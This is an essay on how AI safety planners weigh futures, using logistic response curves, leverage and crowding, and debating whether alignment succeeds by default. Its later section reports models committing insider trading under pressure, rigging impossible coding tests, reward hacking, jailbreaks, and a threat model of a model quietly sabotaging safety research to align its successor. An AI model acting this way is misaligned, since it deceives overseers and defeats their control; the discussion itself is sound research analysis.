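# Three reasons for giving an AI future little weight in safety planning: default success, hopelessness and crowding

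## How planners decide which AI futures to work on

AI safety planning means deciding where money, staff and attention should go to lower the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers do it when they choose projects, and foundations do it when they choose grants. Nobody knows how AI development will go, so planners consider several possible futures. A future, or scenario, is one way AI development could go, described in enough detail for a planner to assign it a probability, called the planner's credence in that future.

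Planners often spend little effort on a future they consider probable, because they expect their work to make little difference there. They may think that things will go well anyway, that nothing can help, or that governments and companies are already doing the work.

### How planners describe a future

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much AI safety planning aims to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes.

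Timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level, and the choice of level matters a good deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. In November 2026 they forecast that this would likely arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially.

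Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) cite their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, as an example of a fast takeoff. In that scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares futures in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 future, the world looks much as it does now, one of today's leading American companies very likely automates AI research first, and governments have made no major investment in safety. In the 2045 future, China is as likely as the United States to lead, and AI has long been part of the economy. MacAskill and Taylor also expect takeoff to be slower if automation comes later,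 because whatever makes each improvement hard to obtain would both delay automation and slow the progress that follows.

### The basic calculation

A planner who wants to compare futures needs three quantities for each: the credence, the stakes (how much better a good outcome would be than a bad one) and the difference that extra effort would make to the chance of the good outcome. The product is the expected value of the effort:

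credence × stakes × change in the chance of a good outcome

Suppose a planner thinks a future has a 20% chance of happening. In that future, a good outcome is worth 100 units more than a bad one, and a project would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%. The project is worth 0.2 × 100 × 0.01, or 0.2 units.

People often shorten this to "credence × stakes × leverage", but that formula works only if leverage means the change in probability alone. MacAskill and Taylor define leverage more broadly, as the "expected impact, given some strategy, conditional on" a scenario, or how much good a unit of extra effort does if that future happens. Their definition already includes the stakes, so multiplying by stakes again would count them twice, and the correct formula is credence × leverage. If the stakes are equal across futures, both formulas rank the futures in the same order.

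Counting stakes as part of leverage matters in practice, as Forethought shows by separating two ways of doing good. The value of work against AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the world that would follow if humanity avoided takeover. A one-percentage-point cut in that risk is therefore worth less in a future where a handful of people would go on to seize power anyway. The value of work to improve the world that follows is the improvement multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids takeover.

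Leverage depends on the strategy as well as the future, so calling a future "low leverage" is incomplete without naming a strategy. Outreach to high-school students can do little if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, because the students will still be students. The same outreach might do a lot by 2035.

The arithmetic simplifies by treating credences as fixed, so it leaves out the value of work meant to change which future happens. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, sorts the possibilities into four "plans". Plan A is an international agreement to slow takeoff. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead over its rivals and uses it for alignment research. Plan C leaves matters to companies that are somewhat concerned about alignment, and Plan D is a race led by a company that is not. Marsh thinks C or D is most likely and A is least likely, but still recommends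 policies that would make A more likely. This is consistent, because a small shift in probability towards a much better future can be valuable. If the chance of a good outcome were 80% under A and 20% under D (invented figures), moving one percentage point of probability from D to A would add 0.6 points to the overall chance of a good outcome.

### Marginal and average effect

Leverage is a marginal quantity because it measures the effect of extra effort. The marginal effect is what one more person adds to the baseline, which is what would happen without that person, including everything everyone else would do. The average effect of a field, by contrast, is everything it achieves divided by the number of people in it.

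The average contribution of people in a field can be much larger than the contribution of one more person. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that returns to effort usually diminish because people take the best opportunities first, and that they most likely diminish logarithmically. If 1,000 people together raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, the average contribution is 0.01 points each. If the total grows with the natural logarithm of the headcount, counting from the first person, it equals k × ln(1,000), so k is about 1.45. One more person then adds roughly k/1,000, or 0.0014 points. A planner who used the average would overstate the value of joining about sevenfold.

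Planners can also underestimate what another person would add to a small field. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* says that returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. A newcomer at that stage may add more than the average person already working on it, and a poor record so far is weak evidence that the next person will achieve nothing.

### What to believe and where to work

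Arguments about AI futures go wrong when people confuse how likely a future is with whether to work on it. The AI safety researcher Mary Phuong separated the question of when to believe that things will in fact go badly from the question of when to focus effort on the worlds where they do.

Imagine a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and spends the whole week on scenarios in which catastrophe is close. A colleague objects that the scenarios are far-fetched. If the researcher had been making a claim about what will happen, the objection would be a serious one, and they would have to argue about probabilities. But the researcher can agree that the scenarios are unlikely and reply that this is where the work might change something. Someone convinced that catastrophe is nearly certain might, for the same reason, spend the week on unusually hopeful scenarios. (The logistic model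 of success, in which effort moves the odds most when the outcome hangs in the balance, gives this habit a mathematical form.)

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney applies the same distinction to timelines, separating how likely each one is from how much impact people can have in it, and finds that likelihood has received far more attention. The most likely timelines can differ from those where people have the most impact, even for someone who only cares about preventing catastrophe. If catastrophe is unlikely, much of the risk may come from futures where powerful AI arrives unusually early, so the planner should focus on dates well before the median. If catastrophe is very likely, the futures in which humanity survives may mostly be ones where powerful AI arrives late, and effort might achieve more there.

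Planners can therefore have good evidence about how bad a risk is and still not know which work to choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts on how severe AI risks are, who is vulnerable and who bears responsibility. It did not cover whether countermeasures would be feasible or effective, and it recommends a separate study of that. A foundation that used the survey to fund work on risks in order of severity would be guessing whether that work was feasible or effective.

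### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

For comparing world problems in general, planners have a common checklist. Importance (also "scale") is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability (or "solvability") is how much of the remaining problem people would solve if they doubled the resources going into it. Neglectedness is how little others are already putting in. According to 80,000 Hours, the funder Coefficient Giving first created the framework. In its quantitative form the three multiply together, and the units cancel:

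good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose that solving a problem would be worth 1,000 units, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling the spending would solve 5% of it. Then another $10 million would buy about 50 units, or 5 units per million dollars.

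The precise definitions help planners avoid double counting. A planner might mark a crowded field down on neglectedness, then mark it down again on tractability because "the easy work is gone", penalizing it twice for the same fact. Tractability is defined in terms of a doubling of effort, and the neglectedness term already accounts for a doubling taking more resources in a crowded field.

Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate. Coefficient Giving, a large user of the checklist, now gives importance significantly more weight than it did a decade ago and tractability somewhat less. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* explains that a cause that looks intractable in year two may become tractable by year five, and cites early support for the American movement to build more housing, which later won major reforms in New York and California. The lesson applies only to AI futures that leave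 time for circumstances to change, as housing reformers had, and not to one in which AI research is automated next year.

The checklist has no term for whether a problem will arise, because malaria already exists. An AI future may never happen, so the planner must also multiply by their credence that it will. In the newsletter Multiplier (2026), Trevor Levin applies this kind of weighting to whether someone heading into AI policy should first take a master's degree. Levin starts with rough weights, endorsed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin then triples the weight of the earliest period, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it is easier to target work at a world like the present one, and cuts the weight of the latest period to a third. Rescaled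 to 100%, the weights become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The latest period drops from the highest weight to the lowest, and the degree no longer looks worthwhile.

Levin adapted those multipliers from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits they may be "totally wrong". But the earliest period ranks above the latest as long as its leverage is more than 40/15, or about 2.7, times the latest period's. The ratio in Levin's figures is nine, so it could be three times too high without reversing the order.

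### Three ways for a probable future to lose out

The same reversal can happen for very different reasons. Suppose a foundation can fund more research teams and is considering three futures. A good outcome is worth the same in each, so the stakes don't affect how it divides its budget. It gives each future a share proportional to its credence in that future multiplied by the gain from adding one team. This rule is crude but sufficient for the example.

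| Future | Credence | Gain in the chance of a good outcome from one team, if this future is real | Credence × gain | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 60% | 0.02 points | 0.012 | 12% |
| Less probable | 30% | 0.2 points | 0.06 | 59% |
| Improbable | 10% | 0.3 points | 0.03 | 29% |

If planners divided the money by credence alone, the most probable future would get 60% of it. It gets 12% because one team can gain so little there. That gain, 0.02, could be small because the future will probably go well by default, because it is hopeless, or because many others are already working on it.

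In one version, progress is slow and ordinary alignment methods work. The chance of a good outcome is 99% before the foundation spends anything, and a team raises it to 99.02%. Default success is the judgment that the outcome will be good without this extra effort.

Suppose now that the probable future is a reckless race that ends within months. The chance of a good outcome is 1%, and a team raises it to 1.02%. This case illustrates hopelessness, the judgment that the outcome will be bad whatever the extra effort achieves.

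Or suppose a frightening accident has led governments and companies to spend enormous sums on AI safety. The outcome is still uncertain, with a 50% chance of success, but a new team would raise that chance only to 50.02%, because others would have made most of its discoveries a few weeks later. This is crowding, the judgment that others already do so much that extra effort adds little or replaces theirs.

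The three names are descriptions, not established terms. In the checklist's terms, hopelessness is a lack of tractability and crowding is a lack of neglectedness. Default success fits less neatly, because the problem may be enormous but very little of it is left to solve.

All three judgments are about a future's leverage, not its probability. The foundation's credence stays at 60% in every version, so by its own estimate the future it has discounted is more likely than not to happen. If it has misjudged the gain there, and the true figure is 0.2 points instead of 0.02, then by its own rule it should have spent 57% of the budget on that future.

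## How extra work changes the chance of a good outcome

The foundation in the example based its whole budget on the gain from one more team, which it had to guess separately for each future. A planner can do better with a response curve, which relates total effort to the probability of a good outcome. The gain from a little more effort is the slope of the curve at the world's current level of effort.

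The chance of success can't keep rising in a straight line as more work is done, because it can't exceed 100%. A project that raises the chance from 50% to 60% could not add ten points to a chance of 95%. Probabilities can't fall below zero either, so planners usually draw a curve shaped like a stretched S, flat at both ends and steep in between.

### The logistic model

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, uses the best-known curve of this shape, the logistic:

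p = 1/(1 + e^−(B + αE))

Here p is the "objective" chance of the outcome people want. Moorhouse and Attubato ask the reader to imagine many copies of present-day civilisation with slightly different starting conditions, and p is the share of copies in which things turn out well. E is the deliberate effort that people add to what they were going to do anyway. B and α are easier to understand in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale 50% is 0, 99% is about 4.6 and 1% is about −4.6, and the formula becomes a straight line:

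ln(p/(1−p)) = B + αE

B is the log-odds of success without the extra effort, and α is how much one unit of effort adds to the log-odds. The gain in probability per unit of effort is αp(1−p), the slope of the S-curve, where p is the probability of success. Forethought calls this gain "movability" to distinguish it from tractability, which measures the share of the remaining problem that people solve. Going from 98% to 99% and going from 80% to 90% both remove half of the remaining risk, so they count equally as tractability, but the second adds ten times as much probability, which is what the expected value calculation uses.

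| Chance of a good outcome (p) | Log-odds | p(1−p) | Slope compared with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.0099 | 4% |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.09 | 36% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 36% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 4% |

A project that adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a good outcome raises its probability by about 0.25 percentage points if it starts at 50%, and by about 0.01 percentage points if it starts at 99%.

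However, a 50% chance of a good outcome doesn't make extra work valuable if the work can't change that chance. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* describes a stranger who asks for someone's wallet and promises in return to save everyone from hell. Otherwise, God's coin toss will decide whether everyone goes there. The risk is 50%, so p(1−p) is at its maximum. But handing over the wallet would almost certainly not change the result, so α is close to zero, and so is its product with p(1−p).

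### Why 1% and 99% look the same

The slope, p(1−p), is the same at 1% and 99%, because swapping p with 1−p doesn't change the product. The foundation's team added about 0.02 to the log-odds both in the future that was going well and in the one that was going badly, so it gained the same 0.02 percentage points in each. A planner who knows only that the slope is small can't tell whether it reflects default success or hopelessness.

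Planners need to know whether a future gets little weight because success is almost certain or because it is almost impossible, since new evidence has opposite effects in the two cases. If researchers discovered that alignment is harder than expected, the log-odds of success might fall by 2.4 in every future. A future with a 99% chance of success would fall to 90%, and a small gain in log-odds there would add about nine times as much to the chance of success as before. A future at 1% would fall to about 0.09%, and the same gain would add only about one-eleventh as much as before. The discovery would therefore be a reason to move effort into the first future and out of the second.

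### What overconfidence does to the slope

When success is already likely, slightly overestimating its chance can make extra work seem much less useful than it is. Suppose a planner believes the chance of success is 99% when it is really 90%. The slope, p(1−p), is 0.09 at 90% but 0.0099 at 99%, so the planner underestimates the value of extra work by a factor of about nine. Close to 100%, the slope is almost proportional to the chance of failure, so anyone who thinks failure is ten times less likely than it is will also think work to prevent it is about ten times less useful than it is.

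In the middle of the curve, errors in the estimated chance of a good outcome hardly affect the slope. Correcting an estimate from 60% to 50% raises the slope by only 4%, and correcting it from 60% to 40% leaves the slope unchanged. But correcting an estimate from 99% to 99.9% cuts the slope about tenfold. Planners who are used to judging errors in percentage points will therefore spend their time on the wrong estimates.

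The same correction would greatly change the foundation's budget. If the chance of success in its most probable future is 90% rather than 99%, and a team still adds 0.02 to the log-odds, each team raises that chance by about 0.18 percentage points, and that future's share of the money rises from 12% to 55%. The foundation could have overestimated the chance of success even if it was right about how probable the future was and how good its teams were.

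Pessimists can make the same error. Someone who gives a future a 1% chance when the true figure is 10% underestimates the slope by the same factor of nine. (A planner who is torn between several values of p needs a further correction, which subtracts the variance of p from p(1−p) taken at the average.)

### The case for aiming at even odds

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the same curve to advise researchers on choosing projects. If humanity's chance of success is a logistic function of the gap between progress on alignment and the difficulty of the problem, progress changes the chance of doom fastest when that chance is 50%. He therefore recommends projects that help in worlds where the chance of doom was 50% over those that help where it was 1% or 99%.

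The advice can lead optimists and pessimists to focus on the same future. Suppose an optimist gives 80% credence to a future with a 99% chance of success, 15% to one with a 50% chance and 5% to one with a 1% chance. The optimist's overall probability of success is then about 87%. If a project could add the same small amount to the log-odds of success in any of the three futures, 82% of the total expected value would come from the future with a 50% chance, even though the optimist thinks that future fairly unlikely. The share is also 82% for a pessimist who swaps the 80% and the 5%, and whose overall probability of success is therefore only about 13%.

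Shlegeris thinks this is why many prominent alignment researchers, whose estimates of doom are well below 50%, concentrate on scenarios worse than they expect. By the same reasoning, pessimists should concentrate on scenarios better than they expect. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly uses the curve to explain why a nearly hopeless project isn't worth improving. The logistic curve therefore doesn't support planning for the worst if you already expect the worst.

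The probability of each future still matters. A little extra work raises the chance of a good outcome about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 99%, so a future at 99% deserves more effort if it is more than about 25 times as probable as one at 50%. The argument also applies only to work that has to aim at one future. Training researchers or building an organisation may help in all three, and the planner should then add up the gains across them, weighted by the probability of each future, instead of choosing one.

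A more serious problem is that if everyone follows the advice, many people will work on the futures at even odds and hardly anyone on those at 90%. At some point a newcomer should presumably choose a less crowded future, but αp(1−p) can't be used to work out when.

### Adding crowding to the model

In the logistic model, other people's work affects leverage only by changing p. If α is constant, one more person adds as much to the log-odds in a field of 10,000 as in a field of ten. A constant α can't describe the crowded version of the foundation's future, where the chance of success was 50% and another team raised it by only 0.02 percentage points. That increase corresponds to adding 0.0008 to the log-odds, one twenty-fifth of what a team added in the other two versions. A smaller α would fit this figure, but the formula doesn't explain why α should be smaller.

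In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt offers a reason why extra effort should count for less in a larger field. He supposes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D units of resources on it and not at all before. Nobody knows D in advance, even roughly. If the problem is very uncertain, a planner might give no tenfold range of difficulties more than a 30% probability. Because the planner's beliefs are spread smoothly over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of resources within any modest range is about equally likely, by those beliefs, to solve the problem.

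If a problem plausibly needs between x and y units of work, and the amount needed is as likely to fall within any one doubling in that range as any other, the chance of success after z units is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). If the range is 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling of work within it adds about ten percentage points. The gain from one more unit is proportional to 1/z. 80,000 Hours thinks such logarithmic returns are the most likely kind.

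Combining this with the logistic model means letting the log-odds rise with the logarithm of effort instead of with effort itself:

ln(p/(1−p)) = C + β ln E

E now has to stand for all the effort going into the problem, including other people's. C is lower for harder problems. Doubling the effort multiplies the odds of success by 2^β, so if β is 1 the odds double, and if β is 2 they quadruple. The gain from one more unit of effort is:

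βp(1−p)/E

This version is an original extension of Forethought's model, made to compare the three reasons for discounting a future. Neither Forethought nor Cotton-Barratt proposes it. The curve is much older. Economists use it to study contests such as wars, lawsuits and election campaigns, and *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares it with the ordinary logistic. The chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts in the ordinary logistic, and on their ratio in the other curve. If the opponent's effort stays fixed, the difference form is the logistic model with α and the ratio form is the version with β.

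In the formula, default success means that p is near 1, hopelessness means that p is near 0, and crowding means that E is large. We no longer need an unexplained α to describe the crowded version of the foundation's future. If β is the same in all three versions, the crowded one has 25 times as much effort going into it.

The formula also shows how default success fits the checklist of importance, tractability and neglectedness. In Forethought's version, importance is proportional to 1−p, the part of the problem that remains, and neglectedness is 1/E. With the new curve, tractability is βp. Multiplying the three gives the formula again, βp(1−p)/E. So default success lowers importance, hopelessness lowers tractability and crowding lowers neglectedness, as long as importance covers only the unsolved part of the problem. Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar result from the uncertain threshold,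 with 1/z as neglectedness and a tractability term that shrinks towards zero for a project such as a perpetual motion machine.

If two futures are equally probable and have the same stakes and β, one with a 90% chance of success offers more leverage than one with a 50% chance when it receives less than 36% as much effort. In that case, someone working on the 50% future should switch to the 90% one.

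### Where one more person adds most

With the ordinary logistic, the slope is always greatest at even odds. In the new version, extra effort raises p but also raises E, which is in the denominator. Setting the derivative of the slope to zero gives β(1−2p) = 1, so the peak is at:

p = (β−1)/(2β)

A peak exists only if β is above 1. It comes at a 25% chance of success if β is 2 and at 40% if β is 5. As β grows, the peak approaches 50% without reaching it. Hirshleifer derived the same expression for the point where increasing returns end in a contest.

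The table below shows how much an additional person raises the chance of success in a field where 1,000 people would bring it to 50%. The gains are in percentage points.

| People already working | Chance of success if β = 1 | Gain from one more | Chance of success if β = 2 | Gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0.083 | 1% | 0.020 |
| 300 | 23% | 0.059 | 8% | 0.051 |
| 577 | 37% | 0.040 | 25% | 0.065 |
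| 1,000 | 50% | 0.025 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 75% | 0.006 | 90% | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 0.0008 | 99% | 0.0002 |

If β is 2, someone who joins 300 people adds about two and a half times as much as someone who joins 100. Below the peak, work by others raises leverage, so a planner who avoids the field because people are starting to join it mistakes a rise in leverage for a fall. 80,000 Hours was describing this pattern when it suggested that returns may increase in very small fields. Above the peak, or at any size if β is 1 or less, each newcomer makes the next one less useful.

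Whether β is above 1 depends partly on how well people understand the problem. The curve is exactly what a planner would expect if their uncertainty about the threshold D followed a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, on a logarithmic scale. A higher β then means a narrower bell. A planner with a β of 2 is 82% sure that the difficulty lies within one particular tenfold range, compared with 52% for a β of 1. Cotton-Barratt has in mind someone who puts no more than 30% on any tenfold range. Their β would be at most about 0.54, so for them there is no peak.

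Cotton-Barratt reached a compatible conclusion when discussing takeoff speed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, had argued that safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs, because people would do far less safety work in total if takeoff was fast. A reader asked whether that depended on where each future sat on an S-shaped curve. Cotton-Barratt replied that such a curve is plausible if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and that there is then probably more marginal impact "towards the left than in the middle of the curve". Believing in the same curve on a linear scale would require a very good understanding of the problem and good grounds for trusting that understanding.

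This doesn't refute Shlegeris, because the two arguments compare different things. If two futures differ only in how hard the problem is, E is the same in both and leverage is still greatest at even odds. If they differ only in how many people are working on the problem, leverage is greater further to the left, where there are fewer people. The amount of safety work differs greatly between fast and slow takeoffs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff might attract hundreds of times as much. The difficulty may well differ too, so a planner needs an estimate of both before using either rule.

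### Where the model goes wrong

The comparisons between futures so far have held α, or β, constant. Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems, and that even on one problem some units of effort may move the log-odds much more than others. It may also vary with p. A future might have a 1% chance of success because a single company refuses to run a safety test that would probably work. Persuading the company could greatly improve the odds, so α would be high even though p(1−p) is low. In another future with a 1% chance, every known alignment method might fail, so another team using those methods would add nothing. The first future would have more leverage than one at even odds if its α were only a little over 25 times as large.

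A planner who suspects that α and p are related has to calculate αp(1−p) for each future and then average the results, because multiplying the average α by the average p(1−p) gives the wrong answer. Forethought recommends the model only where a unit of effort has a clear meaning and moves the log-odds by roughly the same amount whatever the starting chance.

The version with β also has a problem, because it makes the chance of success zero when E is zero. That poorly describes a future in which AI systems turn out to be safe without anyone trying to make them safe. A planner can partly fix this by counting ordinary engineering as effort, since companies have commercial reasons to want products that follow instructions. Alternatively, the planner can return to the version with α, which allows success with no effort.

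Returns don't always follow the logarithmic formula. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with an uncertain part and a routine part that is known to take 1,000 units of work. The first few hundred units can't complete it, however lucky people are. In the opposite case, people know a slow method that will certainly work after 100,000 units and are unsure whether a quicker one exists. The chance of success then jumps as effort approaches 100,000 units, where another unit would add very little value according to the formula.

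Both versions also assume that each unit of effort the planner adds raises the total by one unit. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption about funding and notes that it can be wrong in either direction. Other funders may take a grant as evidence that an area is worthwhile and give more, or they may see that the best opportunities are already funded and give less. If others withdraw half a dollar for every dollar the planner spends, the planner's actual leverage is half what the formula gives.

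Finally, the slope p(1−p) is accurate only for small changes, and some projects are large. Consider an international programme that would add 2 to the log-odds of success. At 99%, multiplying 2 by the slope gives a gain of almost two percentage points, which would take the chance of success above 100%. The true gain, calculated with the full formula, is 0.9 points. At 1%, the slope again gives almost two points, but the true gain is 5.9 because the curve gets steeper as the chance of success rises. The programme would therefore raise the chance of success nearly seven times as much in the future that looks hopeless, whereas a small grant would raise it by about the same amount in either future.

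## Default success: the claim that things will go well without extra help

A planner can use the response curve to work out what follows from a 99% chance of success, but must estimate that chance by other means. People who expect a future to go well without extra effort usually rely on one of four reasons: ordinary training produces aligned systems, commercial incentives punish unsafe products, existing law and norms are sufficient, or AI progress will stall. Evidence against one of these reasons may not weaken the others.

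### The four grounds

Ordinary training has two main stages: companies pretrain a language model on vast amounts of human writing, then reward it for some responses and not others. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values, because the dominant systems learned by trial and error in simulated environments. Pretraining on human text eased that worry. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research and the safety organisation FAR.AI, says that models now come out of pretraining understanding human values "fairly innately".

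The commercial argument is that a company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files will lose the customer, so it has its own reasons to fix the agent. This argument works for faults that customers notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their own work, especially on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. Its author uses AI for such tasks more than most people do, so most customers may encounter the problem less often. But customers are also least likely to complain about these tasks, because the faults are hard to notice.

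Competition further weakens companies' incentive to invest in safety. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this some support when he defended the company's record in a reply reprinted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He listed safety measures that were "very costly to us commercially", including strong safeguards against biological misuse. He had a reason to stress the cost, since the list was meant to show sacrifice, but such measures would pay for themselves if customers reliably rewarded safety.

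Existing law and norms could do what the market doesn't. Courts can make companies pay for damage, and companies might follow ordinary security practice without anyone forcing them. But even the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI will affect society much as earlier technologies did, call for policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), where they make this proposal, they also admit to having been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook and is more worried than they are, similarly told Transformer's readers that safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation.

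If AI progress stalls near present abilities, takeover is unlikely because no system could manage it. But a stall is one of the possible futures, so its likelihood belongs in the planner's credences about which future will happen. If a planner gives a stall a 20% probability, and then also raises the chance of success in the futures where progress continues because progress might stall, the planner has counted the possibility of a stall twice. Forecasts such as the one by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who expect automated AI research in 2027, imply that a stall is unlikely anyway, and a stall that ended after five years would only postpone the danger.

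### Four premises

Whatever the ground, a planner who gives a future little effort because it will go well needs four premises:

1. The outcome is good on the baseline, without the effort in question.
2. The planner has drawn the baseline correctly.
3. "Good" covers everything at stake, including risks that the effort was never meant to reduce.
4. The remaining risk is too small to matter.

If all four premises are true, extra effort can add very little. But the four grounds support only the first premise, so someone with excellent evidence that AI systems are aligned can still be wrong about the other three.

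### The best case for default success

Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, makes the best case for default success, based on the results of ordinary training. He observes that as companies have trained models harder, the models have become better at following their developers' intentions. This is the opposite of the classic worry, which was that developers would train AI on an imperfect stand-in for what they wanted, and that harder training would drive it towards goals nobody shared.

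Some of Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes from cases that others read as signs of danger. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model the role of a stock trader, pressured it to make money and let it learn of a coming merger. The model traded on the tip, which is illegal. Garriga-Alonso compares it to a subordinate guessing what the boss wants but won't say aloud. The behaviour almost disappeared when Apollo's standing instructions strongly discouraged it, and occurred nearly every time when they strongly encouraged it. He thinks a model with a hidden agenda would have been harder to steer.

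He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained simple detectors to recognise lies from a model's internal activity and then penalised the model whenever the detectors flagged a lie. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%, even though the model could have learned to fool the detectors instead of telling the truth, particularly as the researchers never updated them.

Reward hacking has been rarer than he expected. This is when a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as by rewriting a test instead of fixing the program. He reports that each new release does it less and that models admit to it when asked. He is less encouraged by the evidence on jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI found that larger models don't consistently resist jailbreaks better without explicit safety training, and he calls the overall result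 "basically a wash".

One objection is that models behave well because they are too weak to take over. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide plans for world takeover in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and that nobody has found such plans there. He expects developers to use each aligned model to help align the next one, which will be only slightly more capable. He was not fully certain of this when he published it, but he acted on it by quitting his AI safety job in December 2025, telling the publication Transformer that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

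His evidence is good for the models available to him, with some exceptions. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from the same months, cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time in Anthropic's tests, even when the instructions told it to report such tasks and not to rig the answers. Unlike with Apollo's trader, an explicit instruction wasn't enough to prevent the misbehavior.

### Will the next model be harder to align?

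Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that tests alignment methods by trying to break them, is almost as positive about current models. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) calls most of them "pretty well aligned" and discusses why they may not stay that way. In the comments, Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso tried to find out where they disagreed.

Hubinger's main worry was sabotage of safety research. A misaligned model doesn't need to be capable of taking over the world itself, because its developers will probably use it to design its successor. It could align that more capable successor to its own goals and leave the takeover to it. Sabotaging an experiment might only require reversing the sign of a result, which takes so little reasoning that the chain of thought might not reveal the sabotage. Garriga-Alonso answered that developers would have plenty of time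 to examine a suspect model with the help of the previous one, and that he expected sabotage to show up in the chain of thought or in lie detectors.

They also differed over how far apart successive models will be. Hubinger argued that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between each model and the next will grow, making it harder for the older model to supervise the newer one. Whether the gap grows depends on the unit of measurement. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling at regular intervals, but scores based on how often one model beats another have risen in a roughly straight line. Garriga-Alonso compared task length to sound pressure and intelligence to loudness, which people hear as rising evenly while the pressure multiplies. Hubinger conceded that the measurement was tricky, but noted that revenue from AI was also growing exponentially.

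Neither unit measures whether people helped by one model can reliably check the next, which is what matters here. Garriga-Alonso conceded that a proper test would probably have to wait for models that exceed humans, and Hubinger said that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review. So the first premise of default success had decent support for the models of 2025, but much less for models that could cause a catastrophe. Jan Leike, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, calls present work alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

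### Whose work is already in the baseline?

The two researchers did agree that the current level of investment was working. Garriga-Alonso gave Anthropic much of the credit, so he told Hubinger that its researchers should "keep at it, but the rest of us should go do something else". But he added that if literally everyone quit, "we'd be in terrible shape".

Both statements may be true, but success that depends on people continuing to work is not success by default. The "current levels of investment" that seemed to be working included the work of the people Garriga-Alonso was advising to leave. To find out whether outside researchers matter, a planner has to estimate the chance of success without them, and can't infer that from current progress, which includes their work. Some of Garriga-Alonso's evidence came from organizations that are not leading AI developers. Apollo Research ran the trading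 experiment, and FAR.AI ran the study of jailbreaks.

The size of the error depends on how many people act on the advice. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment, half of them outside the leading companies, and together they bring the chance of success to 90%. Suppose also that the odds of success rise with the square of the number of people (β = 2 in the response curve). If one outsider leaves, the chance falls by about 0.018 percentage points, and that person can reasonably say that leaving made hardly any difference. If all 500 leave, the odds fall to a quarter of what they were and the chance of success falls 21 points, to 69%. Multiplying the loss from the first departure by 500 gives only nine points, because each departure lowers the chance by more than the one before. The last lowers it by nearly five times as much as the first.

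A planner can avoid this by naming the people whose continued work the estimate assumes. "Alignment will probably succeed" then becomes "alignment will probably succeed if the companies' safety teams and the outside evaluators stay at their present size". One researcher choosing a career can use that baseline, because one departure hardly changes it. A foundation that pays for most of the outside organisations can't, since it is deciding whether they will exist. (If a planner expects success mainly because others will act, the reason for discounting the future is really crowding.)

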